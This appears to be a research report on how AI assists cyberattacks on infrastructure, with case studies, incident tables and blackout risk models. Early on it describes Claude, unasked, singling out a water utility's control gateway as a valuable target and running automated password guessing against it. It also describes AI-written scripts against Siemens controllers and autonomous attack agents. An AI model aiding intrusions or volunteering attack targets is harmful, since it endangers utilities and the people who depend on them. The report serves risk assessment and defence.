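The attacker had asked Claude to survey the office network, and Claude found a server running a gateway, which passes data between a plant's control systems and its offices and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* notes that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for control systems. Claude still recognized what the gateway was for, rated it a valuable target because of its connection to critical infrastructure,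 and recommended trying to get in.

A single password protected the gateway. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, put together lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered the control systems or could even monitor them.

Of the five steps from break-in to lasting outage, the attacker completed the first and failed at the second. The attacker could not have learned from a password alone how the city's pumps and drains worked together, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial equipment. But the gateway allowed control as well as monitoring, so logging in might have been enough to cause a crude disruption.

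### Attackers who weren't looking for pumps

Claude identified the gateway within hours of the attacker getting into the office network. Dragos stresses this speed, saying that people working by hand usually take considerably longer. The time saved may not matter much by itself. Suppose the utility has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any month. An intruder who needs two weeks to find the gateway then has about a 95% chance of finding it unnoticed, and finding it in an afternoon raises that chance by only about five percentage points.

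The change in what the attacker tried to do seems more important. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 data thieves get into utilities' office networks in a year, and that five of them would think of looking for control systems. If AI points out the control systems to all 100 and half decide to try, the number of attempts rises from five to fifty. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, thieves would go from entering one control system every ten years to entering one a year. Most would still have no reason to stop a pump once they could, though an extortionist might.

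Recognizing the gateway probably didn't take deep expertise, since manufacturers publish documentation for such products, but a thief who had never heard of one could easily have passed over it. Claude seems to have guessed fairly well which system mattered in Monterrey, although Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd, commenting on the Taiwan campaign for SecureWorld, said that an AI agent can't determine which of a victim's systems matter to the business.

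This is one case, and Dragos has an interest in how people interpret it. The company sells software that monitors industrial networks, and it concludes that utilities need such monitoring in addition to firewalls and better passwords. But Dragos also says that it has not observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and it thinks current models offer attackers nothing new that is specific to industrial systems. Its willingness to play down the danger in this way suggests that it isn't only trying to frighten its customers.

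### Scripts for Siemens controllers

On August 19, 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were targeting a widely used family of programmable logic controllers with AI-written scripts. The attackers concentrated on manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

The attackers look for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, for example ones whose owner never changed the default password or installed updates. Their scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's data, settings and program. An attacker who reaches a controller this way bypasses the office network and the kind of gateway that stopped the Monterrey attacker.

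The agencies think the attackers are probably doing long-term reconnaissance and preparing to disrupt operations later. They say the attackers are testing and improving their methods against particular controller models and studying the facilities they can reach. They report no outages caused by the scripts.

The advisory is a little ambiguous about how far the attackers went. It lists changes to controllers' stored data among the things they were already doing, perhaps as tests, but treats changes meant to cause disruption as something for the future. This matters because reading a controller's data usually doesn't affect the equipment, while a careless test could shut down a working plant. The agencies don't say how many controllers the attackers reached or whether any of the changes had an effect.

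The agencies are much more definite about AI's contribution. They write that it is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools against industrial systems, and that it helps attackers adapt when defenders respond. They give no figures for either claim. The scripts rely on an existing open-source library for communicating with Siemens controllers, so other people had already done part of the difficult work.

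How much AI helps therefore depends a lot on who uses it. If a programmer who knows industrial equipment can write such a script in three days, and AI cuts that to three hours, the saving hardly matters in an operation that lasts for months. But someone who would have needed six months of study first might never have tried without AI. The agencies didn't identify the attackers, so it is unclear which description fits them better.

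AI Safety Newsletter discusses the warning alongside Iranian hackers suspected of using AI, but acknowledges that the agencies did not attribute the activity. These scripts are also easy to confuse with the attacks that disrupted US water systems that summer, but CBINEWS reported no evidence of AI in those attacks.

### AI in place of industrial expertise

Attackers who want to damage or stop a plant need to know which computers matter, how to communicate with them, and how the machinery will respond to changes. Claude identified the computers that mattered in Monterrey, and AI helped make it possible to communicate with controllers in the Siemens case. None of the three cases contains evidence that AI could predict how a particular plant would behave.

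John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects AI to further reduce the expertise needed to attack industrial systems. According to CBINEWS, he told a reporter that obscurity had protected these systems because very few people understood them, and attackers usually didn't. Now an attacker can have an AI agent learn how the systems work. Hultquist thinks groups a level below the most capable states will gain abilities that only those states used to have.

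That can be true even if Dragos is right that AI offers nothing new against industrial systems. The methods in these cases were old, but AI made them available to people who didn't know them. If ten times as many people can use a method, whether it is new matters little to the chance of a disaster.

Hultquist's argument is strongest for published knowledge. Claude could read a gateway's manual, and whoever wrote the scripts could draw on public information about Siemens controllers. But no public manual explains what a particular pump in Monterrey does, or which neighborhood loses water if it stops. That information is in the utility's drawings and settings, and its staff know it.

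An agent inside the office network might still find the drawings. In Taiwan, the agents found public documentation for the national login system and used it to plan attacks. An agent with a utility's engineering files could presumably do something similar, and the best models were already good at reading substation files in laboratory tests. It is unclear whether an agent would understand a utility's files well enough to cause serious damage.

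### Weak passwords and exposed controllers

Ordinary security failures gave the attackers their openings. In Taiwan the agents guessed passwords built from employee numbers, and in the Siemens case the attackers looked for default passwords and for controllers exposed to the internet. In Monterrey Claude also tried to guess a password but failed, probably because the password wasn't on its lists, though Dragos doesn't give the reason. Christer Swartz of Illumio says that AI "hasn't introduced a new threat vector" and is only speeding up what attackers could already do.

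This is fairly good news, because utilities can change a password or take a controller off the internet without understanding AI. To use the Siemens scripts after that, the attackers would have to get into the utility's network, as the Monterrey attacker did, and then find a way from there to the controller.

Utilities have to improve their security as fast as the number of attempts grows. If AI raises the number of attempts tenfold and utilities close 80% of the openings, the number of successful break-ins still doubles (10 × 0.2 = 2). They would have to close 90% to keep break-ins at the current level. The calculation assumes that attempts are spread evenly across the openings, and agents that search for the remaining ones would cause more break-ins.

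Closing 90% is harder than it sounds, partly because owners may not know their controllers are exposed when an outside contractor set up the remote access, as the five agencies point out. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, told CBINEWS' source that the American water attacks revealed forty or fifty years of postponed maintenance, including unpatched and discontinued systems. He is less worried about the newest AI models than about those already on the market, which can find configuration mistakes without seeing any source code.

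### What recovered files and official warnings can prove

The attackers' files are the best evidence of AI use in these cases. Investigators can see from them which scripts an AI wrote, how it changed them after a failure and what it tried next. In Monterrey, investigators could also see that Claude had chosen the gateway without being asked, which the utility's network records alone would not have shown.

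Like Anthropic's logs, the files are weaker evidence of what happened to the victim. The evidence for the Taiwan campaign is stronger than Dream's archive alone because the ministry investigated the affected agencies and confirmed both the attack and the use of AI agents. For Monterrey, Dragos concluded that the control systems were untouched largely because it found no trace of an entry. That isn't proof, but it is reasonable, since an attacker who kept so many records would probably have recorded a success.

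Investigators also see only the attackers whose files they can get. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes another case of careless attackers. CloudSEK, a security company in Singapore, found an exposed server belonging to Silent Lynx, a group that had infiltrated government and critical infrastructure networks in Central Asia. The operator used Hermes, one of the agent programs from the Taiwan campaign, mostly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could send it instructions from a phone. The agent had permission to run some potentially destructive commands without further approval. CloudSEK found it helping with espionage, but the same permission could matter a great deal if a similar agent reached a control network.

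Careful attackers leave less evidence, so the known cases probably overrepresent people who are bad at hiding. This could make AI-enabled attackers look less skilled than they are.

Government agencies can draw on victims' reports and secret intelligence, but outsiders usually can't check their conclusions. The main text of the Siemens advisory doesn't explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have excellent evidence, such as records from an AI company, or they may have inferred it from the style of the code, which would be much weaker evidence. They also wrote the advisory to get owners to protect their equipment, and for that purpose warning too early is better than warning too late. The advisory is strong evidence that attackers are interested in these controllers but weak evidence that they could cause a large outage, and it doesn't give an attack rate that could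 be used in a forecast.

*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) covers an FBI notice of December 5, 2026. It reports that attackers have used autonomous AI tools against governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The tools, one of which is called ARTEX, automate the work from the first scan to the theft of data, and combine several small configuration mistakes to gain an administrator's control. The FBI named no victims and, in Constantin's account, described no damage to equipment. It published 102 internet addresses and some identifying signs of ARTEX, which a utility can compare with its own records. A match would need careful checking, because cloud companies reassign addresses and attackers can change the labels that identify the tool.

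## The record of cyberattacks that disrupted infrastructure

Most past cyberattacks on essential services did far too little harm to count as a serious disaster, and the most expensive ones did not reach industrial controls. In July 2026, attackers interfered with dozens of American water systems and reportedly stopped a small British power plant. It is still unclear whether they used AI.

### Seven attacks from 2015 to 2025

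Russia's cyberattacks on the Ukrainian grid began in 2015, years before the full-scale invasion, according to the NPR report *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). The table covers three of those attacks and four others. Preparation is the time between the first known break-in and the disruption.

| Attack | What stopped | Duration | Published cost | Preparation | Method |
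|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | None | At least 6 months | Attackers took over the operators' controls and opened breakers |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's power | Just over 1 hour | None | Months | Malware built for substations opened breakers automatically |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers at companies worldwide | Days to weeks | Over $10 billion | At least 2 months | A data-wiping program spread from an update to Ukrainian tax software |
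| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A pipeline carrying about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel | About 5 days | $4.4 million ransom, about half of it later recovered | About a week | Ransomware on office computers, after a login with a stolen password |
| Ukrainian grid, October 2022 | Power in an undisclosed area | Undisclosed | None | About 4 months | Attackers misused control software that the utility already had |
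| Heating in Lviv, January 2024 | Heat in over 600 apartment buildings | About 2 days | None | About 9 months | Attackers made heating controllers act on false readings |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | No customers lost service | No outage | None | Months at one plant | Attackers wiped computers and damaged control devices |

The 2015 attack cut power to more customers than any other attack with a published count. Each customer is a meter, which can serve several people. If each meter served 2.5 people, about 560,000 people lost power. Even if they all went without it for the full six hours, the outage totaled about 140,000 person-days, or 14% of the total if a million people lost service for a day. At the $140 per person per day implied by GovAI's grid scenario, the damage would be about $20 million, roughly 1/500 of what NotPetya cost.

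The Lviv attack lasted much longer and came in freezing weather. Assuming 150 people per building, 90,000 people went without heat for two days, or 18% of the service threshold.

Grid operators in Ukraine restored power quickly because crews could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. In 2016 the attackers opened breakers and apparently also tried to disable protective equipment. Disabling it could have led to lasting damage when staff restored the power, but the attempt failed.

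NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, cites the attack in Poland as an attempt to disrupt energy supplies through many small generators at once. CERT Polska, the Polish team that investigated, found that the attackers had cut communications with about 30 wind and solar farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attackers also tried to wipe computers at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, but did not interrupt the heating. If they had stopped the heat for two or three days in late December, that alone could have met the service threshold.

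### Why the costly attacks spread through offices

NotPetya could spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to a Danish shipping company because the company ran the same office software as the program's users. It didn't have to be tailored to what each victim did. The attackers who targeted Ukraine's substations, by contrast, had to learn how particular equipment worked, and they could affect only the sites whose equipment they had studied.

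Colonial shut down its pipeline as a precaution, because ransomware had locked its office computers and might spread. The pipeline's controls were apparently still working. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) describes the resulting gasoline shortages and panic-buying on the East Coast. The attack arguably came closer to the service threshold than any other in the table. Millions of people depended on the pipeline, but most of them could still drive on the fuel in their tanks, so it is hard to say how many were without fuel.

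The most expensive recent attack in health care followed the same pattern. In February 2024, criminals locked the computers of Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims for much of the American health system. Doctors and pharmacies went unpaid for weeks, although the attackers had not tampered with any medical devices. The attack cost UnitedHealth, Change Healthcare's parent company, about $3 billion.

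Attackers therefore do not always need to move from the office network to the control network, the step that stopped the attacker in Monterrey. An attack can do a billion dollars of damage without that step if enough organizations depend on the same software or on one company. Attacks on that scale have also required less industrial expertise than the tests on substations and controllers might suggest. AI is better at attacking office networks than control networks, so this part of the record supports the claim, provided that a repeat of NotPetya would count as an attack on infrastructure.

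How much time AI could save depends partly on how long attacks take to prepare. Four of the attacks took at least four months, but the Colonial attack took about a week. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated the 2022 grid attack and thought the attackers might have developed the industrial part in as little as two months. They were experienced and used software that was already on the target's systems. If AI had cut those two months to two weeks, the power cut in Ukraine would have come sooner but would not necessarily have lasted longer.

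### American water systems, July 2026

On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers interfered with the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. They reached industrial controllers directly over the internet, often through a cellular modem, and many of the devices had weak or default passwords. According to the security company LevelBlue's *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026), the attackers locked operators out, leaving them unable to see or control their equipment. At least one victim also found altered controller programs at several of its sites.

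The water plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, stopped working. An operator found on Monday morning that a pump wasn't working, and the city asked residents to save water while they relied on the supply in its water tower. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that, according to Mayor Nate George, staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes.

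The other named victims got off more lightly:

- Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations. Staff ran them by hand, and water levels held.
- South St. Paul lost some automatic controls but kept the water running.
- Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency, though its water and wastewater services kept working.

Fortune (2026) notes that Minnesota counted a system as affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost water.

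The worst reported case was outside Minnesota, in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pumping station at night. Pressure fell, which can let untreated groundwater into leaky pipes, so officials told residents to boil their water. Officials restored service within a few hours, after tests showed the water was safe, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Michigan found nine affected systems, all of which kept operating. In New Jersey, staff at two utilities switched to manual operation and customers noticed nothing.

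Estimates of the campaign's size are based on the number of states affected or the number of attacks. The FBI confirmed reports from at least seven states by July 30, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later put the number at at least a dozen, citing unnamed sources. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, combined press reports with analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS to produce a table of 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. The table, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), rates the attack on the Georgia pumping station as medium in severity and every other attack as low or medium-low.

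In late August CISA reported malicious activity against more than 100 exposed systems in the water sector during July. That is the broadest official count, but it covers targeted systems, and one utility may own several. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* puts the number of affected municipalities at 100, which may treat each system as a separate municipality.

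The campaign that targeted more than 100 US water systems in July 2026 was unusually broad but did little harm in any one place. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* quotes CISA linking the activity to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, and Cybersecurity Dive reports flooding in some places. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't remember so many targets suffering operational effects at once. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) understates these effects when it reports that CISA found no significant disruption and describes the incidents as largely attempts to explore and gain access.

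### What kept the water running

Stored water gave the towns time to respond. A utility with a day's supply in its tower can lose its pumps for 90 minutes without customers losing water, whereas a power cut affects customers immediately. To cut off the water, attackers have to keep the pumps off until the stored supply runs out, or drain the tower.

In the CSIS analysis, Nikita Shah credits the quick switch to manual controls and backup supplies with preventing severe effects. But manual operation requires staff on site. *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026) reports that Braham disconnected its plant from the internet after the attack, so any change to the treatment required a person inside the building, and that the city's public works department had two employees. Staffing a plant around the clock takes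 at least five people on 40-hour weeks. If attackers could keep many towns on manual control for a month, fatigue and mistakes might do more harm than the original attack.

The attackers had evidently found a way to hit many towns at once. The FBI noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, which would have let attackers repeat one method at each of them. Even if the plants themselves were quite different, the way contractors had connected the equipment gave them a shared weakness, which makes a large failure more likely.

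Shared setups may also explain why Minnesota had 36 of the 55 attacks in the CSIS count. Small Wars Journal suggests the attackers chose the state for political reasons, given its prominence in the 2026 elections and President Trump's hostility to its government. A contractor with many customers in one state seems a simpler explanation. Minnesota may also have searched more thoroughly for attacks, since its statewide response began within two days.

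Attackers interfered more subtly in an earlier campaign than they did in July. In April, EPA (2026), the US environmental agency, and its partners warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were attacking industrial controllers in several sectors and had caused disruption and financial losses. According to LevelBlue, the hackers disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. At one victim, they made the equipment look normal while overriding the instructions that kept it within safe limits. Operators notice within hours if they are locked out, but hidden tampering could last much longer, and a water tower offers less protection against it.

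### The suspected Iranian link

The United States had been at war with Iran since February 28. Within days of the Minnesota attacks, US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably responsible. By August 10 they were confident that it was the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to two people who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The government had still not formally attributed the attacks, partly because officials disagreed about which group within the Guard Corps had carried them out. One of the two people thought officials might also be reluctant to contradict Trump, who had publicly blamed Minnesota and doubted that Iran was responsible.

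The public evidence about who was responsible for the Minnesota attacks is thinner than the agencies' confidence suggests. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence about the attacks. TechRadar mentions a leaked memo that relayed a state-level assessment pointing to Iranian-affiliated hackers. CISA's alert in late August did not name any attacker.

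A group called APT Iran said it had attacked Minnesota together with CyberAv3ngers, the Guard Corps-linked group that attacked the controllers in Aliquippa in 2023. APT Iran also claimed access to power grids and telephone networks. These claims don't settle who was responsible. Shah points out that Iranian groups routinely exaggerate what they have done, largely to spread fear.

There may have been more than one attacker. Minnesota's investigators saw similarities in timing and equipment but hadn't established that one attacker was behind all the incidents. LevelBlue says the July attackers targeted different controller models than the earlier Iranian campaign did, which could mean the same hackers had expanded their targets or someone else was copying them. On July 23, days before the Minnesota attacks, someone broke into the drinking-water controls of Saint-Noël, a small community in Quebec,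 and a pro-Russian group claimed responsibility. The operator noticed within about half an hour, and nobody lost water.

Iran is still the most likely culprit for most of the American attacks. The timing, the targets and the previous campaign all fit, and the agencies presumably have intelligence they can't publish. If Iran was responsible, the case weakens the argument that fear of retaliation protects infrastructure, since that fear matters less once the two countries are already at war. Shah argues that the attacks were opportunistic rather than a deliberate escalation. She thinks middle-ranking operators may have acted without orders from Iran's leaders, whose communications the war had damaged. If she is right, deterrence is even weaker, because threatening a government does little to restrain people it doesn't fully control.

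### Four days at a British power plant

The Telegraph reported on August 22 that a cyberattack had also shut down a small British power plant for four days in July, and blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. The British government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not identify the site or say who was responsible (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). The National (2026) reports that CyberAv3ngers is the suspected group.

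The four-day shutdown lasted far longer than the blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but nobody in Britain lost power. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the generator "tiny", according to The Jerusalem Post. The Financial Times described it as a peaker, a plant that runs only when demand is high. Many British peakers run for a few hours a week. If this one normally ran for five hours a week, it would have lost about three hours of generation over the four days.

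Stopping one peaker is therefore almost harmless, but stopping dozens on a cold evening might not be. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai, who warned that the next attack could hit several smaller operators at once. The attackers in Poland tried something similar, but nobody lost power. Whether it would work in Britain depends partly on how many plants share equipment or a contractor, and investigators have published nothing about how the attackers got into the British plant. This lack of information also makes the four-day outage hard to interpret. It may reflect serious damage, or the owners may have been in no hurry to restart a plant they rarely need.

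Most of the coverage also depends on the Telegraph's reporting, as SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* shows. The government's statement supports the claim that an incident occurred, but the claim of an Iranian link comes from unnamed sources.

### Whether the attackers used AI

CBINEWS reported on August 17 that there was no evidence the attackers had used AI in the water attacks. Most of the victims were small systems whose controllers were on the internet with default or weak passwords, so the attackers had little need for AI. Two days later, five US agencies published their warning about AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, and some reports began to link the warning to the water attacks.

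*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) links the AI-generated script to the water attacks by saying that it targets a device that played a key role in them. This is true of programmable logic controllers in general but doubtful for Siemens controllers in July. According to a statement quoted by Forescout, the FBI had seen the new attacks only on controllers from another manufacturer, Rockwell Automation. The link has some basis, though, because the earlier Iranian campaign had expanded to Siemens controllers by July. The same hackers could have used AI-written scripts on some targets and simpler methods on others, but NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA didn't identify the people behind the scripts.

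CPO Magazine reports that CISA has observed attackers frequently using AI tools to write scripts for getting into water systems. If CISA had found this in the July attacks, it would be the strongest evidence so far. But TechRadar and SecureWorld mention no such finding in their coverage of the agency's late-August alert, and CPO Magazine may have combined the alert with the Siemens warning from the week before.

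The simplicity of the attacks is weak evidence about whether AI was used, because the AI agents in Taiwan also got in by guessing passwords. The number of victims doesn't prove that the attackers used AI either. CyberAv3ngers used ordinary methods to compromise at least 75 devices in the campaign that began in November 2023, and a script that tries default passwords can work through a long list of addresses in a day. If AI helped in July, it probably saved the attackers some reading and programming. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers used to need the devices themselves or had to study the manuals at length.

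Nothing published about the British plant shows whether its attackers used AI. Mueller had medium confidence that the same group carried out the British and American attacks, but that assessment does not cover the tools used.

CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written part of a data-wiping program that the attackers used against a manufacturing company in Poland in December 2025, on the same day as the attacks on energy sites. Wiping files is an old and easy technique, so AI may have saved only a few hours of work. The public evidence does not show that AI made a real difference to the success or reach of either the Polish attack or the July attacks.

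The FBI's December notice about ARTEX doesn't change this assessment, since it covers only attacks from October onward and names no victims. Investigators can easily miss AI that attackers used on their own computers, so AI use in the July attacks is unproven but can't be ruled out.

### What so small a record can support

In the eleven years since the first Ukrainian blackout, at least two cyberattacks on essential services, NotPetya and the attack on Change Healthcare, have each cost more than a billion dollars. That is a rate of about 0.18 a year, but with only two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.66, or from one attack every 45 years to two every three years. Including WannaCry, which cost several billion dollars by some estimates, would raise the estimated rate by half.

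None of the known attacks that worked through industrial controls reached any of the thresholds. At the same level of confidence, eleven years without such a disaster is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.27 a year, or roughly one every four years. So the record is good evidence that such disasters are uncommon, but it can't show that they are very rare.

These calculations generously assume that the attacks are independent and the rate is constant. Ukraine accounts for four of the seven rows in the table, and NotPetya started there. The rate would be lower for a country at peace and might be higher for one at war with a capable cyber power. The list also starts when it does because a famous attack happened then, which makes the rate look slightly too high.

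On the other hand, the record is an undercount because some attacks go unreported. The British plant's shutdown stayed out of the news for about a month, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doesn't routinely acknowledge individual incidents. Minnesota hasn't named most of its victims. Ukraine has reasons not to publish the effects of attacks during a war, and a utility may mistake sabotage for an equipment fault. But the missing cases are probably small, since a million people without power would notice even if they didn't know the cause. The record is therefore much better evidence about the worst attacks than about how often attackers cause minor disruption.

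The record also comes almost entirely from attackers working without AI. If AI doubled the rate of billion-dollar attacks from 0.18 to 0.36 a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would fall from 58% to 34%. Three years without one would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had made such attacks more common. Smaller attacks happen often enough to reveal a change sooner, but only if utilities report them and investigators can tell which ones involved AI.

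## Scenario studies and risk models

No known attack through industrial controls has met any threshold for a serious disaster, so past attacks can't show what it would take to cause one. Some researchers have instead imagined one enormous blackout and asked what the attackers would need. Others have broken smaller attacks into steps and estimated how much AI helps at each. Their work gives some reason to think AI makes moderate attacks on utilities more likely. It is much less clear whether AI can combine many such attacks into one large blackout.

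### A hundred million people for a week

In GovAI's scenario, an attack on the US power grid cuts power to around 100 million people for roughly a week and causes $100 billion in damage. That is about $143 per affected person per day, or about 60% of the roughly $240 the US economy produces per person per day. The estimate seems reasonable, since some work continues in a blackout and people make up for some of the lost work later.

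GovAI puts the disruption at roughly 10,000 times that of any grid cyberattack on record. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid caused about 140,000 person-days of disruption, which makes the ratio about 5,000. Counting each customer as one person instead of 2.5, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) seems to do, gives a ratio of about 12,000.

The January 2026 blackout in Caracas, a newer case, may slightly narrow the gap with GovAI's scenario. Georgia Tech attributes the blackout to tampering with the industrial systems that control the flow of electricity. If two million people lost power for six hours (invented figures), that was 500,000 person-days without power, and GovAI's scenario is still 1,400 times as large.

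The table applies GovAI's rate of damage to smaller outages.

| Outage | Person-days without power | Compared with Ukraine in 2015 | Damage at $143 per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 140,000 | 1 | $20 million |
| A million people for a day | 1 million | 7 times | $143 million |
| Seven million people for a day | 7 million | 50 times | $1 billion |
| Ten million people for a week | 70 million | 500 times | $10 billion |
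| 100 million people for a week | 700 million | 5,000 times | $100 billion |

An attack could therefore pass the billion-dollar threshold with a hundredth of the disruption that GovAI studied. Some of the obstacles to the $100 billion attack would hardly matter for a $1 billion attack.

### Keeping the power off

GovAI analyzed two ways attackers could cause a week-long blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it.

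Damaged grid equipment can keep the power off for a long time because it is slow to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of transformers, which can take years. The attackers need access only until they have done the damage. But a grid has spare capacity and can send power by other routes, so they would have to ruin equipment at many sites. They would also have to defeat the devices that disconnect machines before they are destroyed. They would have to do all this at nearly the same time, because staff at other sites would start protecting their own machines once the first ones failed.

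A cascade can reach far more people from fewer starting points. Generators must match customers' electricity use at every moment, and *Quantifying Improbability* (Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis, 2018) explains that a sudden large imbalance spreads across the whole connected grid. Equipment disconnects to avoid damage, which can worsen the imbalance and make more equipment disconnect. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026) gives the blackouts in the United States in 2003 and on the Iberian Peninsula in 2025 as examples of cascades, which it notes can spread in seconds. Neither blackout involved an attack.

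However, the disconnections that spread a cascade also protect most of the equipment from damage, so operators can usually restart it. If a cascade cut off power to 60 million people, roughly the population of Spain and Portugal, for ten hours, they would lose 25 million person-days of power, which would cost about $3.6 billion at GovAI's rate. That would be a serious disaster, but the loss would be less than 4% of $100 billion. To cause a $100 billion loss, the attackers would have to keep interfering while engineers tried to restore power.

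Stockton considers a war in which China delays power restoration for weeks. Grid operators could respond by calling on reserves, importing power from neighbors, or deliberately cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. He proposes that the United States also prepare to split its grid into islands of several states each, so that a cascading failure in one couldn't reach the others. An attacker would then need to cause a separate blackout in each island. But some islands couldn't generate enough power for everyone in them, and splitting the grid electrically wouldn't stop malicious software from moving between utilities.

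### The Lloyd's scenario

The most influential scenario of this kind, *Business Blackout* (2015), predates today's AI. In it, the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined attackers who damage 50 generators in the northeastern United States. Fifteen states and 93 million people lose power, including New York City and Washington. In the mildest version, half the power returns within three days and the rest within two weeks.

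If engineers restored power at a steady pace within each of those periods, the blackout would total about 465 million person-days, two thirds of GovAI's figure. At GovAI's rate, the damage would be $66 billion, but Lloyd's estimated $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Lee and colleagues estimate $60 billion to $200 billion for the same scenario, probably because they counted only direct losses. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* gives about $500 billion. The estimated cost of a large blackout depends heavily on which losses are included, so a threshold in dollars is less precise than it looks.

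Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but placed it among the 1-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to withstand. An event with a 1-in-200 yearly chance has about a 5% chance of happening in eleven years, so the lack of any such attack since 2015 is very weak evidence that Lloyd's was too pessimistic.

Lee and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, tried to estimate the probability of the Lloyd's scenario using data on real power plants. Their imagined attackers had to remove about 18,000 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the region's capacity, by damaging no more than 50 generators. Chance partly determined which plants they got into and whether each attack then worked. The study found the attack possible but improbable in the form Lloyd's described, and considerably more probable if the attackers had slightly more skill, accepted more risk, or were freed from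 some of the scenario's arbitrary limits.

Small improvements in defense also had a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers try 100 sites and need 50 successes. If each attempt independently has a 55% chance of working, they reach their goal 87% of the time. At 45%, they reach it 18% of the time, and at 40%, only 3%. Utilities could therefore prevent most such blackouts without making any one plant very secure. Likewise, if AI modestly raised attackers' chances at every site, a plan that was very unlikely to succeed could become likely to.

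### Why coordination is the limit

GovAI found that attackers on both pathways are limited most by their capacity to coordinate different skills across dozens to hundreds of targets, not by any single narrow technical problem. Breaking into a plant and understanding its machinery take different skills. An attacker who can do both at one site still has to do so at many others, keep all the attacks ready, and strike before the defenders notice.

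Staying hidden may be the hardest part for attackers. Suppose they hold access to 100 sites for a year, with a 1% chance of being discovered at each site each month. Their chance of going undiscovered at every site is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. If the monthly risk is 0.1% per site, their chance of going undiscovered is still only 30%.

A single discovery ruins the attackers' plan only if the victim recognizes the attack and warns others. In the Lloyd's scenario, some power companies notice unusual traffic but take it for a fault, clean the machines and tell nobody. Lee and colleagues left the risk of detection out of their calculations, which they acknowledged was generous to the attackers. The blackout could therefore be much less likely than even their figures imply, at least where utilities share what they find. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) also considers an attack on this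 scale extremely difficult to carry out.

Coordination is hard to test for in an AI model. An AI company can check whether its model finds a certain kind of software flaw, but no single skill would show that the model makes the $100 billion attack possible. GovAI therefore concludes that the scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. It thinks $10 billion attacks may provide more useful capability thresholds because they are easier to carry out.

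The lower figure also has a precedent. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead, a research fellow at GovAI, said that NotPetya, which cost $10 billion, was potentially the most expensive cyberattack in history. He gave the low base rate of damage from cyberattacks as one reason his team is relatively calm about current AI. That base rate comes from attackers without AI, so it is less reassuring if AI changes what they can do, but it does show that a $100 billion attack would be far outside past experience.

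### Multiplying the parts of a risk

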